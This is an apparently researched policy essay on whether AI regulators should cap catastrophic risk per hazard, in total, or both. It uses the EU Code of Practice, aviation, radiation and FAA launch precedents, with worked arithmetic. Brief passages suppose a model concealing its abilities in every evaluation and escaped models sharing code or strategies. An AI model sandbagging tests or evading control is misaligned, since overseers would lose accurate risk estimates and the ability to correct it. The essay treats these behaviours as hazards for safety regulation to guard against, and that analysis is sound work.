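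OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the same gap. It defines severe harm by outcome, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Stelling and colleagues gave it only partial credit for this definition because the company does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to it. A regulator that wanted to limit total risk could borrow any of these definitions, but it would still have to choose a number for the limit.

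### When one domain takes most of the limit

A limit on the total allows a single domain to use nearly all of it. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a way of monitoring AI risk that has this property. They divide an AI system's expected harm among its datasets, hardware and models instead of among hazards, and give each component a maximum. But their criterion compares only the sum of the risks with the sum of the maximums, so one component can exceed its maximum if the others are far enough below theirs.

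Defenders of a total limit can reply that extreme divisions are usually too expensive, because the cost of reducing a domain's risk rises as its share of the limit shrinks. In the worked example, giving the expensive domain 0.97 of the limit and the other three 0.01 each would cost about 309, compared with 36 for the best division. This reply is weaker where a developer can remove nearly all the risk in a domain at little cost, for instance by refusing a whole category of requests.

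Concentration also matters if the limit counts catastrophes without regard to their size. Suppose a typical cyber catastrophe would kill 60 people and a biological one a million. If a developer moves a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from cyber to biology, the chance of a catastrophe as the state laws define it does not change, but expected deaths from that risk rise from 0.006 a year to 100. A limit on expected deaths would account for this increase, but it would depend heavily on the rarest and largest disasters, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

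Errors also don't average out when one domain uses the whole limit. Suppose the estimate for one domain is a third of the true risk. If that domain uses the entire limit, the true total is three times the limit. If it uses a quarter, and the other domains use the rest and are estimated correctly, the true total is one and a half times the limit. So even someone who cares only about the total has good reason to worry about concentrating risk in one domain. Ziosi and colleagues treat as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to make a model's overall risk unacceptable.

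### When different people bear the risks

The opening argument was about one person who faces every risk, but in practice different hazards may threaten different people. Suppose chemical attacks threaten a million people in large cities, cyberattacks threaten a million hospital patients elsewhere, and each hazard has an expected toll of 5 deaths a year. If the developer shifts its safeguards so that the expected toll is 9 from chemical attacks and 1 from cyberattacks, the total is still 10. But each city resident's annual risk has risen from 5 to 9 in a million, and the lower risk to hospital patients does little to make up for that.

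Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds rely mostly on a principle of utility, in which overall welfare counts for more than its distribution. They add that regulators can build in other principles, citing US oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter thresholds for vulnerable groups in places like schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could likewise combine a limit on total risk with a limit on the risk to any one person.

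Separate limits for each hazard would not solve this problem either. A cap on cyber risk would still allow a developer to expose one country's hospitals to all the risk it permits. The objection is also weakest for the largest harms, since a pandemic or a global loss of control would endanger people almost everywhere.

### Offsetting a feared risk with a doubtful reduction

Some established risk management practices explicitly allow offsets. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The US regulator of rocket launches made a related choice when it replaced three separate limits with one. For AI, the case for offsets depends largely on whether anyone can show that the reduction has happened.

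As described earlier, a developer could make room for a riskier biology model by arguing for a lower estimate of the risk of loss of control. It could also claim to have reduced that risk. Suppose the biology model adds 3 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, and the developer says a new training method cuts the risk of loss of control by the same amount. If the true reduction is only a third as large, the total rises by 2 in 100,000 while the developer reports no change.

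A regulator could accept only reductions that independent assessors have confirmed, or demand a safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for margins that cover uncertainty in the assessment and in the safeguards, though Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave them out. For the least understood hazards, the choice of a cautious rule could determine whether a developer meets the limit. In the earlier example, estimates of the risk from loss of control range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. If the regulator used the highest estimate, that domain alone would be at ten times the total limit of 1 in 10,000. The lowest estimate would take up 1% of the limit, leaving 99% for other risks.

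Part of this difficulty is the broader doubt about whether anyone can add such estimates. Even Anterola and colleagues, who recommend expected harm as the basic quantity for misuse, measure it in a different unit for each domain. They also found too little evidence to propose a number for biological risk. A regulator could forbid developers from using reductions in risk in poorly understood domains to justify more risk elsewhere. But it would still need to keep the risk in those domains from growing, and the simplest way is to give each its own limit.

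## The case for limits on each hazard and on the total together

A regulator that prefers a limit on the total, but doubts that it would contain the least understood hazards, can impose both kinds of limit. EU law already requires both kinds of judgement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, providers must reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" of the system are both judged acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, doesn't define "acceptable" or explain how to get from the individual judgements to the overall one.

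The overall judgement may cover more than the individual ones do. The Commission's 2021 proposal required "any" residual risk associated with each hazard to be acceptable. The final text replaces "any" with "relevant", but doesn't apply that word to the overall risk. If a provider dismisses twenty small hazards as irrelevant one at a time, it arguably still has to consider their combined risk. However, the article limits both judgements to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so even the overall risk excludes harms that the provider can do little about.

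Article 9 covers systems with a particular intended use. The nearest equivalent for the most capable general-purpose models is Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice.

### Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Still, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Measure 4.1. Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

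Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer identifies the "systemic risks" from its model, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. It must always include four: CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. To decide whether the risks are acceptable under Measure 4.1, the developer first defines tiers for each risk. It bases the tiers on what a model can do, and may also use how the model tends to behave, estimates of risk or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the current model, so that the developer has described the next level before reaching it. The developer can use other criteria for a risk that tiers don't suit, unless it is one of the four compulsory risks.

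The developer then has to describe in its safety framework how it will use the tiers and criteria to decide whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and justify why this approach ensures that both are. Developers still choose how much risk to tolerate, but CSET considers it critical that they define these criteria in advance so that they can't adjust their tolerance when a launch is near.

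Next, the developer applies the criteria to each risk with a safety margin. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements to the model after the assessment. It must also allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and for safeguards that people might circumvent or switch off.

Measure 4.2 makes the result binding on those who follow the Code. The developer may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the identification, analysis and decision.

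Measure 4.1 lacks a way to combine the tiers. Suppose a model with its safeguards is in the second of three tiers for both cyber and CBRN, and in the first for loss of control. The developer applies its criteria to each risk and finds each acceptable. It then has to reach a conclusion about the overall risk, but the tiers, like other capability thresholds, can't be added together. The Code requires estimates of probability and severity, but Measure 3.4 allows purely qualitative ones, such as "moderate" or "critical". Two moderate risks might together be moderate or critical, depending on what the developer meant by those words.

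The later steps do little to fill the gap. Both Measure 4.2 and Measure 7.2, which requires developers to explain to the EU's AI Office why they went ahead, refer to whether "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. Neither mentions the overall risk separately, though it still counts because both refer back to Measure 4.1. A developer could write a section on each risk, conclude that all are acceptable, and plausibly think it had finished.

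A safety margin that is large enough for each risk may still be too small for the total. Suppose there are four risks, each with a cap of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a limit of 3 in 10,000 on the total. The developer keeps each estimated risk at half its cap, so the estimated total is 2 in 10,000. If only one estimate is half the true risk, the true total is 2.5 in 10,000, which is still within the limit. But if the model concealed its abilities in every test, all four estimates could be half the true risk. Each risk would then be at its cap, and the total would be 4 in 10,000, which is over the limit. The total therefore needs its own margin, large enough for errors that affect several estimates at once.

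### How developers interpret the overall risk

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers who want to follow the Code, notes that the Code requires some process for judging aggregate risk but doesn't prescribe one. It points to three possibilities. A developer could limit the chance of a particular outcome, for example by allowing at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer could instead list severe outcomes to avoid, or follow a suggestion from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and multiply each risk's impact by its likelihood.

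None of these gives a limit on the total. The infrastructure limit combines some risks from different domains, because it would count damage whether criminals or an escaped model caused it. But a developer that set such limits for ten outcomes would again have to ask whether it could accept all ten risks together. Multiplying impact by likelihood gives the size of one risk, and the developer would still need to add up the results and decide how large a sum was too large.

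METR's template commits the developer to stop if either individual or aggregate risks are unacceptable, but it sets no figure for the aggregate. The November 2025 revision still has the developer judge both. METR adds in the revision that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, or that the template is what it would recommend if the law didn't require such a document.

OpenAI and Anthropic handle the overall risk differently. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. Under it, OpenAI reviews residual risk category by category. OpenAI also makes a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, but it does so to decide whether a model has reached a particular threshold. The Code requires tiers for all four compulsory risks, so an overall finding would have to include harmful manipulation, which OpenAI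 has not yet worked out how to grade.

Anthropic does make a separate overall judgement in the regular risk reports described earlier, but states no limit. For the EU's rules, it relies on public documents, including its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

The public may not be able to see how a developer has interpreted the requirement. Signatories have to give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it, but CSET points out that they need to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET's account of the Code includes a test that every identified risk must reach an acceptable level, but no separate test of the overall risk. The AI Office is well placed to explain what the judgement of overall risk requires, because it chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make them apply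 the Code consistently.

### Radiation doses and medical devices

Radiation protection has used two levels of limit for decades. In its 2007 recommendations, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most national rules follow, sets a dose limit for members of the public of 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources combined. The limit for workers is 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years. A dose in millisieverts accounts for the harm different kinds of radiation do to different organs, so doses from gamma rays and inhaled dust can be added together. The total excludes a patient's own medical treatment and natural background radiation, which gives the average person more than 2 millisieverts a year.

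The ICRP also recommends a dose constraint for each source, which is lower than the dose limit. The operator of a planned facility uses the constraint as a ceiling when designing its protection. For radioactive waste disposal, the recommended constraint is about 0.3 millisieverts a year. A person exposed to three sources at that level would receive 0.9 and stay within the limit, but a fourth source would bring the dose to 1.2, above the limit. None of the four operators would have exceeded its constraint, and none would necessarily know about the others. The EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection therefore requires the public authority to ensure that the constraints are consistent with the limit on a person's total dose.

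Regulators must not allow planned activities to take anyone over the dose limit, whereas a dose above the constraint mainly signals that the operator should investigate and improve its protection.

Medical devices are closer to the AI case, because the manufacturer has to combine different hazards from one product. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their risks, requires the manufacturer to set out its criteria for acceptable risk in a written plan. The manufacturer then estimates the risk from each hazardous situation, adds controls, and compares the residual risk with the criteria. If a residual risk is too high and further controls are not practicable, the manufacturer can try to show that the benefits outweigh it. Once all the controls are in place, the manufacturer evaluates the overall residual risk, taking every individual residual risk into account, and weighs it against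 the benefits of using the device.

Since the 2019 edition, the standard has required the plan to include a method for evaluating the overall risk and criteria for accepting it, but it doesn't specify which method to use or how much overall risk is too much. The method can be a review by a group of experts, including clinicians. Such a review can find problems that adding up the individual risks would miss. For example, each alarm on an infusion pump may reduce one hazard on its own, but if the pump has fifteen alarms, nurses may start to ignore them all.

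The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* requires a defence project to consider, before accepting a system's risks, whether it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk of the identified accidents "individually and in total". Considering the total can matter even when the risks are well below any limit, because a safeguard may be too expensive to justify by its effect on any one accident but reasonable given its effect on all of them.

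These precedents support two kinds of total. The radiation limit adds up one person's doses from many operators. ISO 14971, the defence procedure and Article 9 add up the hazards of one product, and the Code's overall systemic risk does the same for a single model. Under these product rules, ten models could each be acceptable but together pose an unacceptable risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on an expert meeting in Oxford, points out that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, and that it is hard to determine how large this risk is or which systems contribute to it. A closer equivalent of the radiation limit would add up the risks people face from all models, and a public authority would have to keep track of the total.

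### When the two limits conflict

A developer can always meet both limits by never releasing the model, so the limits can't contradict each other. But a safeguard that brings a model within one limit may push it over the other. Suppose the regulator caps biological risk at 2 in 100,000 a year and total risk at 10 in 100,000. A model with a biological risk of 3 and a total risk of 9 breaks only the biological cap. Its developer trains it on examples of harmful answers, which lowers the biological risk to 2 and the total to 8. But training on examples of bad behaviour can make such behaviour harder to identify later, and the Code tells developers to report this limitation where it applies. If this raises the risk of loss of control by 3, the total rises to 11 and breaks the total cap.

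The regulator can't allow either version, although the original would have met a limit on the total alone and the retrained one might have met a set of separate caps alone. The biological cap also led the developer to produce a version with more total risk. The developer may find a third version that satisfies both limits, but that would take more time and safety work. If it can't, people lose the benefits of a model that would have been allowed under a limit on the total alone.

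One solution is to treat the separate caps more like radiation constraints. A breach would lead to an investigation and a search for better safeguards, while the limit on the total would remain firm. Another is to follow ISO 14971, which lets the manufacturer argue that the benefits outweigh a particular risk. Both make sense for hazards that assessors can estimate reasonably well. They are less attractive for loss of control, where the reason for a separate limit was that a developer could too easily argue the estimate down. The Code has neither exception, but because developers define "acceptable" themselves, they can build the flexibility into their own criteria, where it is harder for outsiders to notice.

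Combining domain caps with a limit on the total keeps some of the waste that a single limit avoids. If a cap is tight in a domain where reducing risk is expensive, the developer has to spend money there that would reduce risk more elsewhere. The regulator can reduce this waste by making the domain caps fairly loose and relying on the total limit for most of the protection.

### When the overall test changes a decision

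The loosest useful caps and the tightest ones follow from simple arithmetic. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the separate caps, and R the limit on the total. If the domains don't overlap, the limit on the total can stop a model that passes every cap only if

R < c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

and the cap on domain i can stop a model that passes the limit on the total only if cᵢ < R. With four caps of 1 in 10,000, a total limit of 4 in 10,000 never makes a difference, because no model can exceed it without breaking a cap. A total limit of 1 in 10,000 makes all four caps redundant. Both levels matter if the total limit is, say, 2.5 in 10,000. A regulator that divides its total limit into shares, and makes each share a cap, therefore gets nothing from checking the total again, unless the individual assessments have missed something.

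Caputo and colleagues explain risk tiers with an example in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The same figures can illustrate a test of overall risk. Five independent risks of 1% each would all pass, but the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 4.9%, almost the level they call unacceptable. If all five risks came from one model, a developer that looked only at each risk would release it, while one that applied the same standard to the total would at least hesitate.

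Without numbers, the overall test can easily become a formality. A developer can write that the overall risk is acceptable because each individual risk is, and Measure 4.1 doesn't clearly rule this out. A regulator could check whether the overall test adds anything by asking the developer to describe a model that would pass every individual test but fail the overall one. If the developer can't, either the overall test is redundant or the developer hasn't decided what the test is.

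A developer can limit total risk without estimating probabilities. It could adopt a rule that no risk may be above the second tier after safeguards, and that no more than two risks may be in the second tier. A model with three risks in that tier and none above it would meet the limit on each hazard but fail the limit on the total. This rule is crude, because the second tier in cyber may represent far more risk than the second tier in CBRN, and the developer could evade it by merging two categories. But compliance is measurable, the developer can publish the rule in advance, and it would sometimes lead to a different decision than separate limits alone would.

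The overall test can also catch assumptions that hold for each domain on its own but not for all of them together. Suppose a company's reviewers can check 1,000 alerts a day from the systems that monitor its model. The cyber assessment assumes that they will check 500 alerts, the biological assessment 300 and the sabotage assessment 400. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but together they require 1,200 checks, so 200 alerts a day go unread. Somebody has to compare the three assessments to notice this, but they don't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

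In other cases the limit on the total makes little difference. If one risk is a hundred times larger than the others combined, the total is nearly equal to that risk, so a well-chosen cap on it will usually keep the total within its limit too.

Large uncertainty in one domain doesn't always prevent a decision about the total either. Suppose the limit on the total is 10 in 100,000 a year, and each domain that assessors can estimate has a cap of 5. If cyber risk is 4, biological risk 4 and chemical risk 3, each is under its cap, but together they come to 11, so the model fails the limit on the total even if the risk of loss of control is zero. If chemical risk is 1 instead, the three come to 9, and whether the model passes depends on the risk of loss of control. With the earlier range of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 for that risk, the total could be anywhere from about 9 to 109 in 100,000.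 An uncertain estimate can therefore be enough to reject a model but not to approve it. The regulator could apply the total limit only to the three domains with usable estimates and limit loss of control separately, but it would then have no limit on the overall risk.

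## What separate limits add up to

A limit on the total only matters if it is lower than what the separate limits already permit together. For expected harm, that amount is the sum of the separate limits. If a regulator allows each of four domains 5 expected deaths a year, it allows 20 in all. This is true even if one cause could set off several of the harms, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The regulator only has to measure the harms in the same unit and count each death in only one domain.

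The probability of at least one catastrophe is harder to work out, because it depends on whether catastrophes in different domains tend to happen together.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the yearly probabilities of a catastrophe in each domain. However the domains are connected,

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the risk in each of four domains is at a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 0.001 if the four always happen together. That would be the case if, for instance, the theft of a model's weights would cause all of them and nothing else would cause any. If no two of them can happen in the same year, the chance is 0.004. If they are independent, it is 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴, or about 0.003994.

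Whether the events are independent makes little difference here because two rare events seldom happen in the same year. It matters more at higher probabilities. Four limits of 10% permit a 34% chance of at least one catastrophe if the events are independent and 40% if no two can happen together. Anterola and colleagues use the formula for independent events in their cyber model, where attackers can enter a network by phishing or through a software flaw. If phishing works 30% of the time and the flaw works 20% of the time, the attackers get in 44% of the time, rather than the 50% you would get by adding the two.

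A common cause can bring the chance of at least one catastrophe well below the sum of the separate chances, but expected deaths stay the same. If each of the four catastrophes would kill 1,000 people, expected deaths are 4 a year in all three cases. Complete overlap would mean 4,000 deaths at once about every 1,000 years, while events that exclude each other would mean 1,000 deaths about every 250 years. A regulator that looked only at the chance of a catastrophe would consider complete overlap four times better than mutually exclusive events.

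A regulator can use the upper bound without knowing how the domains are connected. To keep the total risk within 1 in 1,000, it can cap each of four domains at 1 in 4,000. If the true risk in each domain is within its cap, the total is within the limit. At worst, the caps are four times stricter than necessary.

### Several developers over several years

The same addition applies across developers and years. If five developers each have a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year in each of four domains, the permitted total is 4 × 5 × 1/10,000, or about 0.2% a year. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Five is a low count, since *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Thirteen developers with these limits could create a 5% chance of catastrophe over a decade.

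These figures assume that every developer's risk equals the limit for each hazard every year, and that neither the limits nor the number of developers changes. They also assume that each limit covers all of a developer's models together, and that the catastrophes are independent. Developers will often be below their limits, so the first assumption makes the total too high. The assumption of independence between developers is more doubtful, and the error it causes depends on the hazard.

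If a terrorist group can get the same help from five developers' models, it needs only one of them. The total risk may be much closer to one developer's risk than to five times that risk. A reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives an extreme example, in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a very dangerous AI system. If the first success leads to catastrophe 90% of the time, whoever achieves it, the total risk is 89.28%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points, although it would pose a 72% risk on its own.

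For loss of control, adding the risks is more reasonable, because each model is another system that could escape. Williams and colleagues note that if one model carries a 1% risk of loss of control, two such models could double the risk. Several escaped models might also exchange code or strategies. Models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination, and an attacker might need two of them to carry out an attack. If each developer assesses only its own model, neither may count that attack, and the true total could exceed the sum of their estimates.

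### Baselines that move with each release

Developers can miss this accumulation if they measure only marginal risk, as in the earlier example of ten models that each stayed within a marginal limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only 2023-level technology, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

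In the earlier example, each model added a fixed amount of risk. If a developer instead accepts any model that raises the existing risk by up to 10%, twenty releases can multiply that risk by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially, and objects most strongly to doing so for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Risk still accumulates if each model adds a fixed amount, but more slowly.

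Some companies also use their competitors' models as a baseline. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to this in at least six of the thirteen frameworks. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if another model with the same dangerous ability is already available with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in this situation, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly treats the added risk as minimal if an open model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, though it acknowledges that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm could follow.

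Williams and colleagues doubt that total risk stays the same when a developer lowers its safeguards in response to a competitor's riskier model. For misuse, it would stay the same only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. The least careful developer could also end up setting the baseline for everyone. A moving baseline need not have this effect. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system may not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art, so the permitted increase is zero.

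Another solution is to keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without any language models and then the increase they cause. A fixed baseline shows how much risk grows from one model to the next. But assessors who compare each model with it separately can still overlook the combined risk from several developers' models, so somebody also has to estimate the overall risk. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover both marginal and overall risk, which GovAI sees as a way for the company to signal that the industry's risk has become too high.

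### Why a narrower limit should be stricter

Koessler and colleagues say a threshold should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios, which follows from this arithmetic. They apply the same reasoning to time, so a limit that counts only harm within one year should be stricter than one that counts harm within five.

The rule also extends to developers. If a regulator would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from the whole industry, and there are five developers and four domains, the twenty limits have to average 1 in 20,000. The limits can differ, because the rule holds only if other things are equal. A domain that contains half the risk may need more than a quarter of the total.

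### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Civil aviation shows how regulators can derive separate limits from a total. The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the combined chance of a crash from all of them. A catastrophic failure condition is a failure or combination of failures that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people.

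A historical appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to the standard that British regulators wrote for Concorde in the 1960s. The regulators assumed about one severe accident per million flight-hours and estimated that roughly 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to be at most 1 in 10 million per flight-hour.

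To check this, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators came to see as "onerous and somewhat impractical". They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the total equally:

10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ per flight-hour for all the conditions

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for each condition

Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, gives the same derivation and states that the number 100 is arbitrary. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. Under its current guidance, manufacturers should show that each catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, but they need not add the probabilities together.

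The total that the limit permits therefore depends on how many conditions an aircraft actually has. An aircraft with 50 conditions, all exactly at the limit, has a total of 0.5 in 10 million, half the original target. One with 300 has a total of 3 in 10 million. The FAA can also accept an estimate up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. If all 300 conditions were that high, the total would be 9 in 10 million, almost the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British regulators started with. In practice, many conditions may be far below the limit. If the 300 averaged a tenth of it, the total would be 0.3 in 10 million.

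Regulators can also apply a limit to a machine very different from the one it was written for. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the EU's aviation regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to certain electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. If such an aircraft had only 20 catastrophic conditions, the same limit on each would add up to a fifth of the original total.

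Aviation has other protections against a wrong count. The FAA doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, except in very narrow circumstances, and it doesn't treat the numbers as sufficient evidence of safety. It has kept the numbers because aircraft that meet its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes to check their assumptions against.

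The FAA also warns that failures may not be independent. If a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails 1 time in 100, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent. If the same trick defeats both, the chance is 1 in 100. A common cause makes it more likely that both safeguards fail, though it can lower the chance of at least one catastrophe across several domains. An AI developer that relies on both a classifier and a monitoring system could wrongly treat their failures as independent and underestimate the risk even within a single domain.

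### Dividing a total between AI domains

An AI regulator following the aviation approach would have to choose a total, count the domains and decide how to divide the total between them. It could divide the total equally, in proportion to each domain's current risk, or in the way that costs least, as described earlier.

The table compares the three for a limit of 10 in 100,000 a year on the total. The current risks are invented, and the costs follow the formula from the earlier example, aᵢ/rᵢ, where aᵢ is 16 for cyber, 9 for biological, 1 for chemical and 4 for loss of control.

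| | Risk now | Equal shares | In proportion to current risk | Cheapest division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 12 | 2.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Biological | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Chemical | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Total risk | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost | 6.1 | 12 | 12.2 | 10 |

Equal shares require the least information, which is why they suited aviation. But here they would force the developer to cut cyber risk by almost four-fifths while allowing chemical risk and the risk of loss of control to rise.

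Dividing the limit in proportion to current risk would halve the risk in every domain, but it would give the most room to the domain where the developer has left the most risk. A developer that expects this also has an incentive to give a high estimate for a domain before the regulator divides the total and a low one afterwards. The method is almost useless where estimates are very uncertain. With the earlier range of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 for loss of control, that domain's share of the limit could be anywhere from under 1% to about 85%.

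To find the cheapest way to divide the total limit among domains, the regulator would have to rely on developers' own cost figures, so a developer could exaggerate the cost of cyber safeguards to request a larger share for cyber. Equal shares are cruder, but a developer can't change them by altering its estimates.

Whichever method the regulator uses, adding a domain raises the permitted total unless the regulator lowers the other limits. If it starts with four equal limits of 2.5 in 100,000 and adds a fifth of the same size for harmful manipulation, the total rises from 10 to 12.5 in 100,000. To keep the total at 10, the regulator has to reduce every limit to 2 or take the new share from some of the other domains. Adding a fifth domain raises the total by 25%, whereas adding one failure condition to a list of 100 raises it by only 1%.

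Adding the cap doesn't necessarily raise the actual risk. If manipulation was already a danger, it previously had no limit, and the new cap may well reduce it. But the original limit of 10 in 100,000 never covered manipulation, so the regulator has to decide whether to accept that much risk with manipulation included or without it. It can easily avoid this decision by defining the total as the sum of its parts. Banerjee and Raju define it this way for the components of an AI system, and suggest that others could add components such as human oversight or external tools. Each new component with its own maximum would then increase the total automatically. If the regulator fixes the total first, it can only give a new domain a share by reducing the shares of others.

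## How US launch regulation replaced three limits with one

Aviation regulators divided a total into separate limits, but for commercial rockets the FAA combined separate limits into one. A failed launch can drop debris on people, release toxic propellant, or send out a pressure wave that breaks windows far away. Until 2016, the FAA limited each of these hazards separately to 30 expected casualties per million launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 expected casualties per million launches from all three hazards combined.

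### Why the limits were separate at first

The FAA took the figure of 30 in a million from the US Air Force in 1999 and at first applied it only to debris. In 2000 it proposed the same figure for all three hazards combined, but commenters objected that this was too strict. The FAA later wrote in the Federal Register (2014) that it had considered a higher combined limit and thought an assessment of total risk would be "an ideal approach", but had no historical data to justify a higher number. In 2006 it instead gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million. Together these allowed 90 in a million, three times the combined limit proposed in 2000, even though the FAA had rejected a higher combined limit for lack of data.

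The FAA also doubted that it could add the three risks. Analysts who don't know where people will be during a launch usually assume the worst case for each hazard. For blast, that means everyone is indoors near glass. For toxic gas, it means at least some people are outside. Adding the two results can count the same person as both indoors and outside. The hazards also injure people in different ways, so a casualty from gas might not be equivalent to one from debris.

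By 2014 the FAA no longer considered these problems serious. It counted only injuries at level 3 ("serious") or above on a six-level medical scale, whatever the cause, and it expected companies to make realistic assumptions about where people were. It also argued that any error from adding the risks together would be small, because one hazard usually accounts for most of the total. For a 2012 SpaceX launch, the estimates were 98 to 121 in a million for debris, less than 10 in a million for toxic release and practically zero for blast.

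### Why the FAA changed the rule

The FAA argued that the number of people a launch could seriously injure matters more than how it injures them. Under the old rule, a launch with a risk of 31 in a million from debris and none from the other two hazards failed, while a launch with a risk of 30 in a million from each of the three hazards passed, even though its total risk was almost three times as high.

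The FAA now also had the experience it had lacked. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 in a million, the Air Force adopted a limit of 100 in a million for the three hazards combined. NASA did the same that year, after about 129 launches. More than 100 other US launches and re-entries had carried estimated risks well above 100 in a million without causing casualties.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a clean record was likely under either limit. Even if all 5,000 launches had carried a risk of 100 in a million, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.5. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, told the FAA that the success of the few missions flown under waivers was statistically irrelevant. The FAA replied that it wasn't relying on those missions. The law allows it to regulate launches only as far as necessary to protect the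 public, and the Air Force and NASA had concluded that the data didn't justify a total limit below 100. But when Blue Origin asked for a limit ten times higher, the FAA refused, partly because too few launches had safely exceeded 100. The FAA seems to have chosen 100 more because the agencies agreed on it than because of the casualty record.

The old limits had also become hard to apply. By 2014 the FAA had waived them for every commercial mission to the International Space Station, and for some other launches. Some of these waivers already relied on a combined limit. In its *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch*, for the 2013 launch of a research satellite, the FAA waived the limit on blast but capped the total at 100 in a million. It sometimes allowed a higher total. The FAA's *Office of Commercial Space Transportation; Amended Waiver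 for Launch and Mission Risk* (2014) raised the limit for a test flight of the Orion capsule from 165 to 218 in a million. The agency later said that it had wrongly counted some planned impacts after the rocket reached orbit.

The FAA expected the new rule to make 38 waivers unnecessary between 2016 and 2025, saving companies and the government $8.3 million to $16.7 million. Its 2014 proposal had estimated savings of $0.3 million to $1 million from the same 38 waivers. The estimate grew mostly because the FAA raised its figures for the time each waiver request takes, from 56 to 160 hours to 1,717 to 2,443 hours for the company, and from 58 to 190 hours to 1,040 to 3,120 hours for its own staff. The savings are therefore very uncertain, and small for an industry-wide rule over ten years.

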